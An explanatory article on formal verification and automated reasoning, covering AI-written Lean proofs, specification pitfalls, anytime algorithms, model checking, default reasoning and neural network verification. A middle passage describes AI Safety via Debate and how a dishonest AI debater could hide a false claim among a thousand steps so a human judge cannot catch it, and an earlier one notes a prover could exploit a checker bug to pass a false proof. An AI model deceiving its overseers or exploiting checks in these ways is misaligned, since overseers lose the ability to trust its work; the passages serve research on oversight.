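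Before AI provers, a large formal proof could take a decade. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only 99% certain it was right. Hales therefore started a project in 2003 to check the proof by computer and finished it in 2014.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its AI systems, including AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, had scored 28 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, equivalent to a silver medal. Two years later, AI systems were formalising whole research areas. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that AI then did it in 11 days.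 Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean.

That is roughly 2,100 lines per page. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof is called the de Bruijn factor (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). Verifying a program also takes many more lines than the program itself. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) needed 237,000 lines of Lean to verify 16,700 lines of cryptographic code, about 14 lines for each line of code. When people wrote every line of proof by hand, this length made verification too expensive for most software. The length matters much less when agents write the lines and a kernel checks them in minutes.

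People still have to specify what should be proved. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verifies a library in hours, but only after it receives a precise contract for each function and a set of trusted facts about the arithmetic. One of its proofs covers only the portable version of a widely used implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, not the faster versions written for particular processors.

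### The statement may not say what its author meant

A kernel can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but only a person can judge whether that statement captures what was intended. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works, and writes the specification "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order, so the kernel will accept a proof that the program is correct. The programmer also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

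For the Riemann hypothesis this risk is small, because the statement is short and many people have read it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it well before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In ordinary notation it reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

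The condition s ≠ 1 does not appear in most textbooks. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) a placeholder value. If the placeholder were 0 and the condition were missing, the formal statement would be false even if the hypothesis is true. A reviewer has to know about such conventions to judge whether a formal statement is right.

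Mathematicians can also agree that a proof is valid but disagree about what it settles. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of another famous prize problem. The proof concerns a version of the equations with an outside force acting on the fluid. Lean accepted the proof, but Superinteressante reports that mathematicians were still debating whether it answers the original question.

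A proof can also assume what it was supposed to show. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists two ways this happens in Lean. An author can declare an extra axiom, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which lets Lean accept everything that depends on it. A simple command exposes both by listing the axioms behind a theorem. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

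The specifications for software are much longer than one line. Chaudhuri and his colleagues wrote that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications", according to Tom's Hardware. They tested the result by putting two previously fixed bugs back into isolated copies of libsignal, and the system proved that both faulty versions were insecure. If the specification had been too weak to exclude these bugs, the system might have proved the faulty versions secure. The test is good evidence about those two bugs, but it cannot rule out other mistakes in the 26,000 trusted lines.

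### The checker may have a bug

A kernel is a small program, but it can still have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. Automated provers make this more serious, because a prover that tries a huge number of candidate proofs and keeps whatever the kernel accepts could accidentally exploit a bug and return a "proof" of something false.

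The usual protection is to run several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages, since such checkers are unlikely to share a mistake. The joint statement on the Riemann proof also mentions that the checkers read an exported file containing only the steps of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original library could not affect them.

According to the statement, there are also formal proofs that the checkers con-leche and con-ron cannot accept an incorrect proof. These proofs need assumptions too. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's logic never leads to a contradiction needs at least one assumption that this logic cannot prove. Very few mathematicians doubt the usual assumptions, so the remaining risk is tiny compared with the risk of a wrong specification.

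### The next search may fail

Every published proof comes from a search that succeeded. A list of such proofs shows that a prover can solve hard problems, but it does not give the number of failed attempts or an upper bound on the time the next problem will take.

Forecasts made just before the Riemann proof were far too pessimistic. thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that a week before the announcement, forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. If experts and forecasters couldn't tell that the best-known problem in mathematics was within reach, an engineer has little basis for predicting that a prover will settle a new safety property by next month.

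Better AI cannot remove this uncertainty completely. An AI prover is a computer program, so the undecidability of first-order logic limits it too, and no formula can give a time limit that is always long enough.

Some claims follow from their premises but have no short proof in the system the prover uses, so searching faster does not help. The pigeonhole formulas, for example, have no short proof in resolution. A stronger system may have a short proof, which is one reason Lean can handle some problems that a SAT solver cannot. But Gödel proved that if a consistent system includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in that system.

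It is also hard to tell from a long proof whether a shorter one exists. In October 2026, OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. The 17 million lines of Alpöge's library are therefore weak evidence of how short a proof of the hypothesis could be.

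### Checking a claim by questioning the prover

A checker can sometimes verify a claim that has no known short proof by asking the prover questions that depend on random numbers. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. The machine guard shows how it works. As before, d, m and b are 1 if the door is open, the motor has power and the blade is running, and 0 otherwise. The four conditions that describe an accident give the product

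P(d, m, b) = (1 − dm) × (1 − b(1 − m)) × d × b,

which is 1 for a row that satisfies them all and 0 for any other row. The prover claims that the total over all eight rows is 0, so no accident is possible. The checker first asks for a formula in d that gives the total over the four combinations of m and b. It confirms that the formula's values at d = 0 and d = 1 add up to 0, then replaces d with a random number and asks the prover to justify the resulting value in the same way.

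| Variable | Formula from the prover | Values at 0 and 1 add up to | Random number | Value to justify next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | d − d² | 0 | 3 | −6 |
| m | 3m − 9m² | −6 | 2 | −30 |
| b | −15b − 15b² | −30 | 4 | −300 |

At the end the checker calculates P(3, 2, 4) itself and gets −300, as claimed. If the total were not 0, the prover would have to send a wrong formula at some point. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values, so if the checker picks each number from a billion possibilities, a false claim has at most a six in a billion chance of surviving all three rounds. With n variables the checker needs n rounds instead of checking 2ⁿ rows, but the prover may still need exponential time to compute its answers. Building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every question in PSPACE has an interactive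 proof with a polynomial-time checker.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei borrowed the idea in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges. Whenever one system makes a complicated claim, the other disputes part of it, until they disagree about a step that the judge can check. With perfect debaters, a polynomial-time judge could decide every question in PSPACE this way. But real debaters have limits, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest one could exploit them. It might split a false claim into a thousand steps, at least one of which must be wrong, but neither debater can find which. Because the honest debater cannot point to an error, the judge cannot distinguish the argument from a sound one.

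Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides the claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each step is true. The prover must then pick a step and argue that its estimate is too high or too low. The estimator no longer has to find the error. If it gives each of the thousand steps a probability of 99.9%, it has allowed for one false step on average, and a prover that doesn't know which step is false cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong. The guarantee holds only for arguments in which small errors in the estimates have little effect on the final answer. A chain of a thousand independent steps that must all be true does not meet this condition for errors of 0.1 percentage points, because lowering every step's probability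 from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the whole chain to about 37%.

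## What can a reasoner report when its time runs out?

A reasoner that reaches its time limit without a proof or a counterexample can often report something more useful than "unknown". It might give a range that contains the right answer, or a number of steps within which no error can occur. How far the user can trust the report depends on the method. When stopped early, most methods may miss a true conclusion but won't assert a false one, though some can.

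### Bounds that tighten with time

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a program that gives a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it. They listed three properties: the user can suspend and resume the program with little overhead, it returns some answer whenever it stops, and its answers improve with time in a well-behaved way.

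One example is a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it studies an image, the more likely it is to be right. The robot can decide how to divide its time by using a performance profile, which is a graph of an answer's value against the time spent on it. Suppose it has three seconds for two objects. Successive seconds add 60, 20 and 5 points for object A, and 50, 15 and 10 for object B. The robot should spend two seconds on A and one on B, for a total of 130 points. If it spent all three on A, it would get only 85.

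A search for a proof has a much less convenient profile, because it has no value until the program finds the proof, when it gains its full value at once. Dean and Boddy call this one-shot improvement and conclude that a robot that depends on it can perform poorly when the available time varies. Many optimisation problems are better suited to being stopped early, because a program can approach the answer from above and below.

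The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a given set of places. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour 855,597 units long through all 24,978 cities, towns and villages on a map of Sweden. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tour of Sweden* gives this length as about 72,500 kilometres. Nobody knew that this tour was the shortest until May 2004, according to *SW24978*, the university's dated log of the computation.

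Any tour gives an upper bound, since the shortest tour cannot be longer. A lower bound takes a separate computation. The program gives each pair of cities a variable that is 1 if the tour links them directly and 0 if it does not, and requires every city to have two links. It then lets the variables be fractions between 0 and 1 and drops the requirement that the links form a single loop. This easier problem, called a relaxation, still allows every real tour, so its minimum cannot exceed the length of the shortest tour.

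Take six cities in two groups of three, where links within a group have length 1 and links between the groups have length 10. The cheapest solution of the relaxation is two separate triangles with a total length of 6. But every real tour has to cross between the groups at least twice. The program adds this as a further condition, called a cutting plane. Six cities with two links each have six links in total, and at least two of these now have length 10, so the lower bound rises to

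2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24.

A tour of length 24 exists, so it is the shortest.

When further cutting planes hardly raise the bound, the program splits the problem and computes a bound for each part. For example, one part may contain the tours that use a particular link and the other the tours that do not. The lowest of these bounds holds for the whole problem, so the program can stop at any time with a valid lower bound. For Sweden, cutting planes alone gave a lower bound of 855,391. The University of Waterloo describes five subsequent runs with splitting, each starting from a better relaxation than the last.

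| Run | Lower bound | Most that a better tour could save | Subproblems | Subproblems still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855,493 | 104 | 2,011 | 1,006 |
| 2 | 855,528 | 69 | 2,965 | 1,482 |
| 3 | 855,579 | 18 | 10,355 | 4,634 |
| 4 | 855,583 | 14 | 14,367 | 5,886 |
| 5 | 855,597 | 0 | 167,263 | 0 |

According to the log, the second bound dates from 2 June 2003. From then on, the researchers knew that the shortest tour was between 855,528 and 855,597 units long. A better tour could save at most 69 units, which is less than 6 kilometres out of 72,500. For someone who has to drive the route, this bound is almost as useful as a proof that the tour is optimal.

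Closing the last 14 units of the gap took a fifth run, with more than eleven times as many subproblems as the fourth. That run finished in January 2004, and the researchers then spent until May checking the 14,827,429 cutting planes they had used. The whole computation took 84.8 years of processor time. The gap between the bounds therefore shows how much is left to gain but is a poor guide to how long the rest of the search will take.

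A range also settles some yes-or-no questions. In June 2003, the researchers could prove that no tour was shorter than 855,500 units, but they did not yet know whether one was shorter than 855,590. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recommends that buyers of routing software require a record of the proposed route, the conditions it meets, its length and any lower bound that others can check. A solver with no lower bound should report that it has none, because its route could be 1% or 50% too long. Some neural network verifiers compute bounds in a similar way.

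### Searching to a fixed depth

Circuits and programs run in steps, and an error may appear only after many of them. Bounded model checking searches for errors within the first k steps. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced it in 1999, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. Let I(s) mean that the system can start in state s, T(s, s′) that it can go from s to s′ in one step, and B(s) that s is a forbidden state. A SAT solver then looks for states s₀ to sₖ that satisfy

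I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)).

If it finds such states, they form a complete record of how the error happens. If none exist, the user increases k and tries again.

*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) gives an example in which two programs must never use a shared resource at the same time. Two digits record which program is using it. The system starts at 00, moves to 01 or 10 when one program takes the resource, and then returns to 00. Suppose a fault also allows a step from 10 to 11, where both programs use the resource. A search limited to one step (k = 1) finds nothing wrong, because it reaches only 01 or 10. With k = 2, the solver finds the sequence 00, 10, 11.

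A search that finds no error within k steps proves that there is none if every reachable state can be reached within k steps. Biere and colleagues call the depth that guarantees this the completeness threshold. It is 1 for the two programs without the fault, since they can reach both 01 and 10 in one step and can never reach 11.

The threshold is often hard to compute. Biere and colleagues express it with a quantified Boolean formula, which can be much harder to evaluate than a SAT formula. A SAT solver can instead find the longest path that never repeats a state. The threshold cannot exceed the length of this path, but it may be far lower. In a system of a million states where each state can follow any other, one step is enough to reach any state, but a path without repetition can have 999,999 steps.

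The threshold can also be too high to be useful. A counter with forty binary digits takes about a trillion steps to reach its highest value. According to Biere and colleagues, a search in 2003 usually could not reach errors beyond about 80 steps in a reasonable time. Solvers have improved a great deal since then, but a step-by-step search still cannot reach an error that occurs only when the counter is full.

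Induction can sometimes avoid the search. The user proves that a claim holds at the start and that no step leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. Suppose the counter starts at 0, goes up by two at each step and returns to 0 after its highest even value, and the claim is that it never shows 7. Induction on this claim fails because 5 satisfies it and the next value is 7. The counter never shows 5, but the induction covers every state that satisfies the claim, including unreachable ones. Induction works on the stronger claim that the value is always even, because 0 is even and adding two to an even number gives an even number. This rules out 7, which is odd, and the short argument covers about 550 billion reachable states. Finding the stronger claim is the hard part, and users typically have to do it themselves.

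The 1999 experiments included both proofs and partial results. For a circuit that rotates the contents of a set of registers, the solver could also find the longest path without repetition, so its search amounted to a proof. Another circuit shares a resource among several users and is supposed to grant every request eventually. The researchers did not know how long a counterexample to this claim could be, so they reported only that there was none of length 5 or 10. When they removed some of the assumptions the claim depended on, the solvers found a counterexample almost immediately.

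A result for k steps can be all a user needs. If a device always returns to its starting state within k steps, for example because a timer resets it, a search to depth k covers everything it will ever do.

### Enclosing every possible run

Unlike bounded search, which examines only some of the real behaviour, an over-approximation covers all of it, along with some behaviour that is impossible. The best-known method for programs is abstract interpretation, which Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. Patrick Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* represents each run of a program as a curve that shows how the values of its variables change over time. An analyser encloses all these curves in a simpler region, so if the region contains no error, no run can produce one.

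The simplest regions are ranges of numbers. Suppose a program reads a number x between 0 and 10 and divides by x + 1. The divisor is between 1 and 11, so the analyser correctly reports that the program never divides by zero. Now suppose the program sets y to 10 − x and divides by x + y. Both x and y are between 0 and 10, so an analyser that tracks only ranges places their sum between 0 and 20. It raises an alarm because that range includes zero, but the alarm is false because x + y is always 10. An analyser that also tracked the relation between x and y would avoid the false alarm, but it would need more time and memory.

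Loops require more care, especially under a time limit. Suppose a counter i starts at 0, and a loop adds 1 to it until i reaches 1,000. An analyser that follows the loop round by round finds that i is 0, then between 0 and 1, then between 0 and 2. If it stopped there and reported that i is at most 2, it would be wrong. It would also approve a program that divides by i − 500 inside the loop, although that program fails when i reaches 500.

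The usual remedy is called widening. When the upper end keeps rising, the analyser replaces the range with "0 or more". Adding one to a number in this range gives another number in the range, so the range covers every round of the loop. The analyser can then use the loop's condition to reduce the range to 0 to 1,000. If it stops before finding a range that covers all the runs, it has proved nothing, but it can safely stop at any point while reducing the range, because every range it computes then still covers them all.

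The method can handle large programs. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors, such as division by zero. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. Proving that the software also steers the aircraft correctly would need a different specification. Astrée's designers had adapted it to this kind of control software, and on other programs it may raise many false alarms that engineers have to investigate by hand.

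### Approximating entailment from both sides

Marco Schaerf and Marco Cadoli combined two approximations of logical entailment in *Tractable Reasoning via Approximation* (1995). Any proof from the first is correct, as is any refutation from the second. The user chooses a set S of variables for the program to treat exactly, and the program treats the rest in a simplified way. As usual, the program adds the negated conclusion to the premises and writes everything as clauses.

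- To look for a proof, it drops every clause that contains a variable outside S. If the remaining clauses contradict one another, so does the full list, and the conclusion follows.
- To look for a counterexample, it keeps every clause but deletes the variables outside S from it. The shortened clauses are harder to satisfy, so any situation that satisfies them also satisfies the originals, and the conclusion does not follow.

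The device with an alarm, bell, camera, display and extra battery, for which a, b, c, d and e stand, had these five conditions:

¬c ∨ d, ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ e, ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e, c ∨ d, a ∨ b.

To test whether they imply that the device has no alarm, the program adds the clause a. If S contains a, c and d, the clauses it keeps for a proof are ¬c ∨ d, c ∨ d and a. These can all be true together, so the program has no proof yet. The shortened clauses include ¬a ∨ ¬d, which contradicts those three, so the program has no counterexample either and answers "unknown". If the user adds e to S, the program keeps the first four conditions and a. These contradict one another, which proves that the device has no alarm without considering the bell.

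To test whether the device must have no camera, the program adds the clause c instead, and S contains every variable except e. The shortened clauses are all true if the device has a bell, a camera and a display but no alarm. The device can therefore have a camera, with or without an extra battery.

Schaerf and Cadoli define the two approximations as families of logics, each with one logic for every choice of S. For a variable x outside S, the logics that give proofs allow x and ¬x both to be true, so any clause containing either is easy to satisfy and the program can ignore it. The logics that give refutations make both false. As S grows, each family settles more questions, and its earlier answers still hold. When S contains every variable, both families agree with ordinary logic.

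The running time grows with 2 to the power of the number of variables in S, multiplied by the length of the formula. With 20 variables in S, the program tries at most about a million combinations, even if the formula has thousands of variables. But nobody knows in advance which variables to choose, and sometimes no small set is enough. In the pigeonhole formula for 21 pigeons and 20 holes, removing any single clause makes the rest satisfiable, so the program finds no proof until S contains all 420 variables.

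### Restricting the language

A designer can also reduce the risk of a timeout before anyone asks a question, by using a language, such as Horn rules, in which hard questions cannot arise. In *Expressiveness and Tractability in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (1987), Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman described a trade-off: the more a language can express, the longer it can take to work out what follows from statements in it.

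They had shown in 1984 that adding one feature to a description language can make reasoning much harder. In their simple language, a user could join descriptions with "and", require all of an object's parts to be of some kind, and require it to have at least one part. A program could decide quickly whether one description implied another. When they also allowed descriptions of selected parts, such as "all parts that have a sensor", deciding this became at least as hard as propositional entailment.

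This is because the larger language can imply alternatives without using "or". Suppose every machine part that has a sensor is approved, and every part whose sensors are all digital is approved. Then every part is approved. The first statement covers parts with a sensor, and the second covers parts without one, because a part with no sensors has no non-digital sensors. The program has to consider both cases, just as it would if the statements contained an "or".

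In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991), Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued that restricting the language makes a supposedly general-purpose system useless for many purposes. Users must find an awkward way to encode whatever the language cannot express, or reason about it outside the system, so the system is fast because it leaves the hard part to them. Doyle and Patil preferred fully expressive languages with approximate reasoning, and wanted to judge a system by its overall usefulness instead of its worst-case running time.

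Besides the full language, the World Wide Web Consortium's OWL 2 standard defines three restricted versions, called profiles, in which the basic reasoning tasks take polynomial time.

- OWL 2 EL suits large vocabularies. It can express "has some part of this kind" but not "or", "only" or "at most two". The medical vocabulary SNOMED CT, with more than 300,000 concepts, largely fits within it, and specialised reasoners can sort all of these into a hierarchy in seconds.
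- OWL 2 QL suits large collections of data. A program can turn a question about the ontology into an ordinary database query.
- OWL 2 RL suits systems based on rules, which can draw conclusions by forward chaining.

If an ontology fits a profile, a complete reasoner for that profile correctly reports both what follows and what does not. If the user had to delete axioms to make the ontology fit, anything the reasoner proves still follows from the original, but an answer of "does not follow" is valid only for the shortened version.

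Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes a similar trade-off for all sufficiently expressive AI systems. He defines certainty C as one minus the highest probability of error on any input, and scope S as the length of the shortest descriptions of the possible inputs and outputs. He conjectures that C × S never exceeds some constant, but offers no proof. The definition of scope is weak because a very short program can list every possible text, so the set of all texts has a small S despite being enormous. The definition of certainty is also weak because it counts "unknown" as an error, so it does not allow for a sound reasoner that accepts any question and declines to answer the ones it cannot settle.

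### When stopping early produces a false answer

In ordinary logic, extra premises never invalidate a proof, so a proof found before the deadline remains valid whatever the rest of the search would have found. Many practical systems also draw conclusions from the absence of a proof, and continuing the search could overturn those conclusions.

One such method is negation as failure, which Keith Clark analysed in 1978 and which the programming language Prolog uses. If a program completes its search for a proof of P without finding one, it concludes "not P". People read timetables the same way. If no train is listed at three o'clock, they conclude that none runs then. That inference depends on reading the whole timetable. Similarly, a program cannot use this method to conclude "not P" from a search that timed out, because it has searched only part of the places where a proof might be.

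Default rules, which Raymond Reiter formalized in 1980, carry the same risk. A default such as "birds fly" applies unless the program can derive an exception, for example that the bird is a penguin. To apply it correctly, the program has to establish that no exception follows. No program can do this in every case in first-order logic, so a practical system searches for a while and then assumes there is no exception.

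Suppose that a patient takes ten medicines, one of which is simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. A doctor wants to add the antibiotic clarithromycin and asks a program whether this is safe. The program has five statements to work with:

1. Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme CYP3A4.
2. CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin.
3. If one drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down another drug, the level of the other drug in the blood rises.
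4. A raised level of simvastatin can cause serious muscle damage.
5. If no dangerous interaction follows, the new drug is safe to add.

Statements 1 to 4 imply that the combination is dangerous. But suppose the program checks the ten medicines one at a time and runs out of time after six, before it gets to simvastatin. It has not derived an interaction, so it applies statement 5 and reports that clarithromycin is safe. With a few more seconds, it would have derived the interaction and reported that clarithromycin is unsafe.

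The program should instead report that it found no interaction with six of the medicines and name the four it did not check. The doctor can then look those up. The designer could also reverse the default, so that the program treats a drug as unsafe until it has finished checking. A timeout could no longer produce a false "safe", but it could delay an antibiotic that the patient urgently needs.

Even a completed search can give a false answer if a fact is missing. Without statement 1, the program would report that clarithromycin is safe, no matter how long it ran.

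### How Cyc handled time limits

Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984, is the best-known attempt to reason with defaults on a large scale. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes a knowledge base of tens of millions of statements that people wrote by hand. Nearly all of these statements, such as "people love their children", are true only by default. Cyc's language is more expressive than first-order logic because Lenat's team considered anything less too limited for what people say in ordinary conversation.

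A general theorem prover is extremely slow in such a language, so Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One handles relations that form chains, such as "is located in". It stores the results of all the chains in advance, so it can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. When experts could do a task much faster than Cyc, the team asked them how they did it and often built a new reasoner from the answer.

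Cyc sets a time budget that depends on the application, for example how long a person will wait during a conversation. It skips reasoners it expects to take too long, interrupts those that exceed their own estimate, and suspends work on a question when the budget runs out. It used to call its general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat writes in a footnote that the team switched the prover off about ten years earlier, because more than a million queries in a row that reached it had timed out. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

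These queries were not typical, since the specialised reasoners had already failed on them. But they show that a general method can be almost worthless as a fallback under a realistic deadline, even though it could in principle prove things that the specialised reasoners cannot.

With default rules, missing an argument can also change the answer. Cyc collects the arguments it can find for and against each possible answer and usually prefers the more specific ones. In Lenat and Marcus's example, teachers typically sit for most of the day, gym teachers are an exception, and a particular gym teacher may be an exception to that exception. Suppose this gym teacher does sit for most of the day. A program that finds only the first rule gives the right answer, but if it has time to find the second rule and not the third, it gives the wrong one. Because more time can make the answer worse, such a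 program does not meet Dean and Boddy's condition that answers improve steadily.

Lenat and Marcus note that failing to conclude P is different from concluding that P is false. Cyc can show every step and source behind each argument, which helps a user find a false premise but cannot reveal an argument that Cyc had no time to find. Outsiders would find it hard to measure how often Cyc misses arguments this way, because it is a closed, proprietary system, as *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) points out.

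The table compares the methods on the assumption that the premises are true and the programs have no bugs.

| Method | What it reports | Which error it can make | What the user may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided bounds | The best solution so far and a limit on any improvement | The range may be too wide to be useful | The best possible value lies within the range |
| Bounded search | An error, or "no error within k steps" | It misses errors after step k | A reported error is real; "no error" covers k steps, or all steps if k reaches the completeness threshold |
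| Over-approximation | "Safe" or an alarm | An alarm may be false | "Safe" is a proof, provided that the region covers every run; an alarm needs investigation |
| Approximate entailment | "Proved", "refuted" or "unknown" | It may answer "unknown" until S contains nearly every variable | "Proved" and "refuted" are both final |
| Restricted language | "Follows" or "does not follow" | It ignores premises that the language cannot express | "Follows" holds for the full set of premises; "does not follow" holds only for those the program used |
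| Defaults and negation as failure | A conclusion, unless the program has derived an exception | It may assert something false | After a timeout, only that the program found no exception in the part it searched |

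## How much can be proved about a neural network in the time allowed?

A verifier can often determine whether small changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer, even for some networks with more than a hundred million parameters. Large language models are far beyond what verifiers can handle, because they are much bigger and nobody knows how to write most of the properties people care about as formulas.

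The usual question is whether every input in some region gives an acceptable output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines it in this way for a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of unacceptable outputs S. The verifier tries to show that

for every x in X, f(x) is not in S.

For example, X might contain a photograph of a stop sign and every version of it in which each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range. S then contains the outputs that rank some other sign first. Researchers call it local robustness when no image in X produces an output in S.

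### Why the question is NP-complete

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units. Such a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and outputs

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

Once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula. If linear inequalities also define the region and the unacceptable outputs, a program can check in polynomial time whether any input in the region fits that pattern and gives an unacceptable output. The pattern is therefore a certificate for a counterexample, which puts the search for one in NP. But if n units could each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns to consider.

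Guy Katz and colleagues stated in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange found and repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). One gap was that the proof relied on guessing an input made of real numbers without establishing a limit on how many digits they need. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Their extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves that limit directly and shows that ReLU units alone are enough to make the problem hard.

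The machine guard shows how a network can encode a logical question. As before, d, m and b are 1 if the door is open, the motor has power and the blade is running. Consider the output

p = ReLU(d + m − 1) + ReLU(b − m) + ReLU(1 − d) + ReLU(1 − b).

The four terms stand for rule 1, rule 2, "the door is open" and "the blade is running". Each is 0 if its condition holds and 1 if it fails, so p is 0 exactly when all four hold. A network also accepts fractions, so a second output adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each of the three variables. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. An accident is possible if and only if some input makes both outputs 0.

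The same construction turns any 3-SAT formula into a network with one unit per clause and two per variable. A fast program for finding counterexamples in networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Proving that a network has no counterexample is coNP-complete, like propositional entailment.

### Bounds first, then splitting

The standard method begins by computing a range for every unit. Take the small network

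y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x from 0 to 1.

The true value of y is always 0. A program that tracks only ranges calculates that each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, so it can prove only that y is between −1 and 1. If it splits the input range in half, each ReLU varies by 0.5 within either half, so it can prove that y is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each further round of halving halves the error. Proving that y stays within 0.01 of zero takes seven rounds, which produce 128 pieces.

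The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 2⁵ = 32 pieces, and doing this seven times gives 2³⁵, or about 34 billion. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Halving each of their ranges once gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces, a number with 925 digits.

Verifiers therefore try to tighten their bounds before they split. One way is to record how values depend on the input with a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre point plus several directions, with a limit on how far a point may move along each. In the example, x is 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is between −1 and 1. Both ReLUs are on, so each outputs 0.5 + 0.5e, and the verifier computes a difference of exactly 0 without splitting.

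If x goes from −1 to 1 instead, the ReLU may be on or off. Its graph has a bend at 0, and the program encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line is (x + 1)/2. The lower line can be ax for any slope a from 0 to 1. The program can then bound y from above by

(x + 1)/2 − ax.

With a = 0 or a = 1, the largest value of this expression is 1, which is no better than using ranges. With a = 1/2, the expression equals 1/2 for every x, so by symmetry y is between −1/2 and 1/2. The program can then split on whether x is negative. If x is negative, both ReLUs give 0, and otherwise both give x. In each case y is 0, so these two pieces complete the proof.

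A typical verifier combines these steps:

1. It looks for a counterexample by trying inputs and adjusting them to make the output worse.
2. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole region. If the bounds exclude every unacceptable output, the property is proved.
3. Otherwise it splits the region, either by halving the range of an input or by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases for one unit, and repeats the process on each part.

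Splitting on units eventually ends in a ReLU network, because the network is linear once every unit is fixed as active or inactive. If time runs out first, the proofs for the completed parts are still valid, but any of the other parts may contain a counterexample.

### From days to seconds on ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu system tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues tested their 2017 verifier on 45 networks that compute its advice. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. One property to be proved is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking every on-off pattern of the 300 units separately would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ checks.

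According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. The winner needed only about two seconds for many of them. Better bounds and the small number of inputs to split made the problem manageable, though computers also became faster in those years.

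### The 2026 competition

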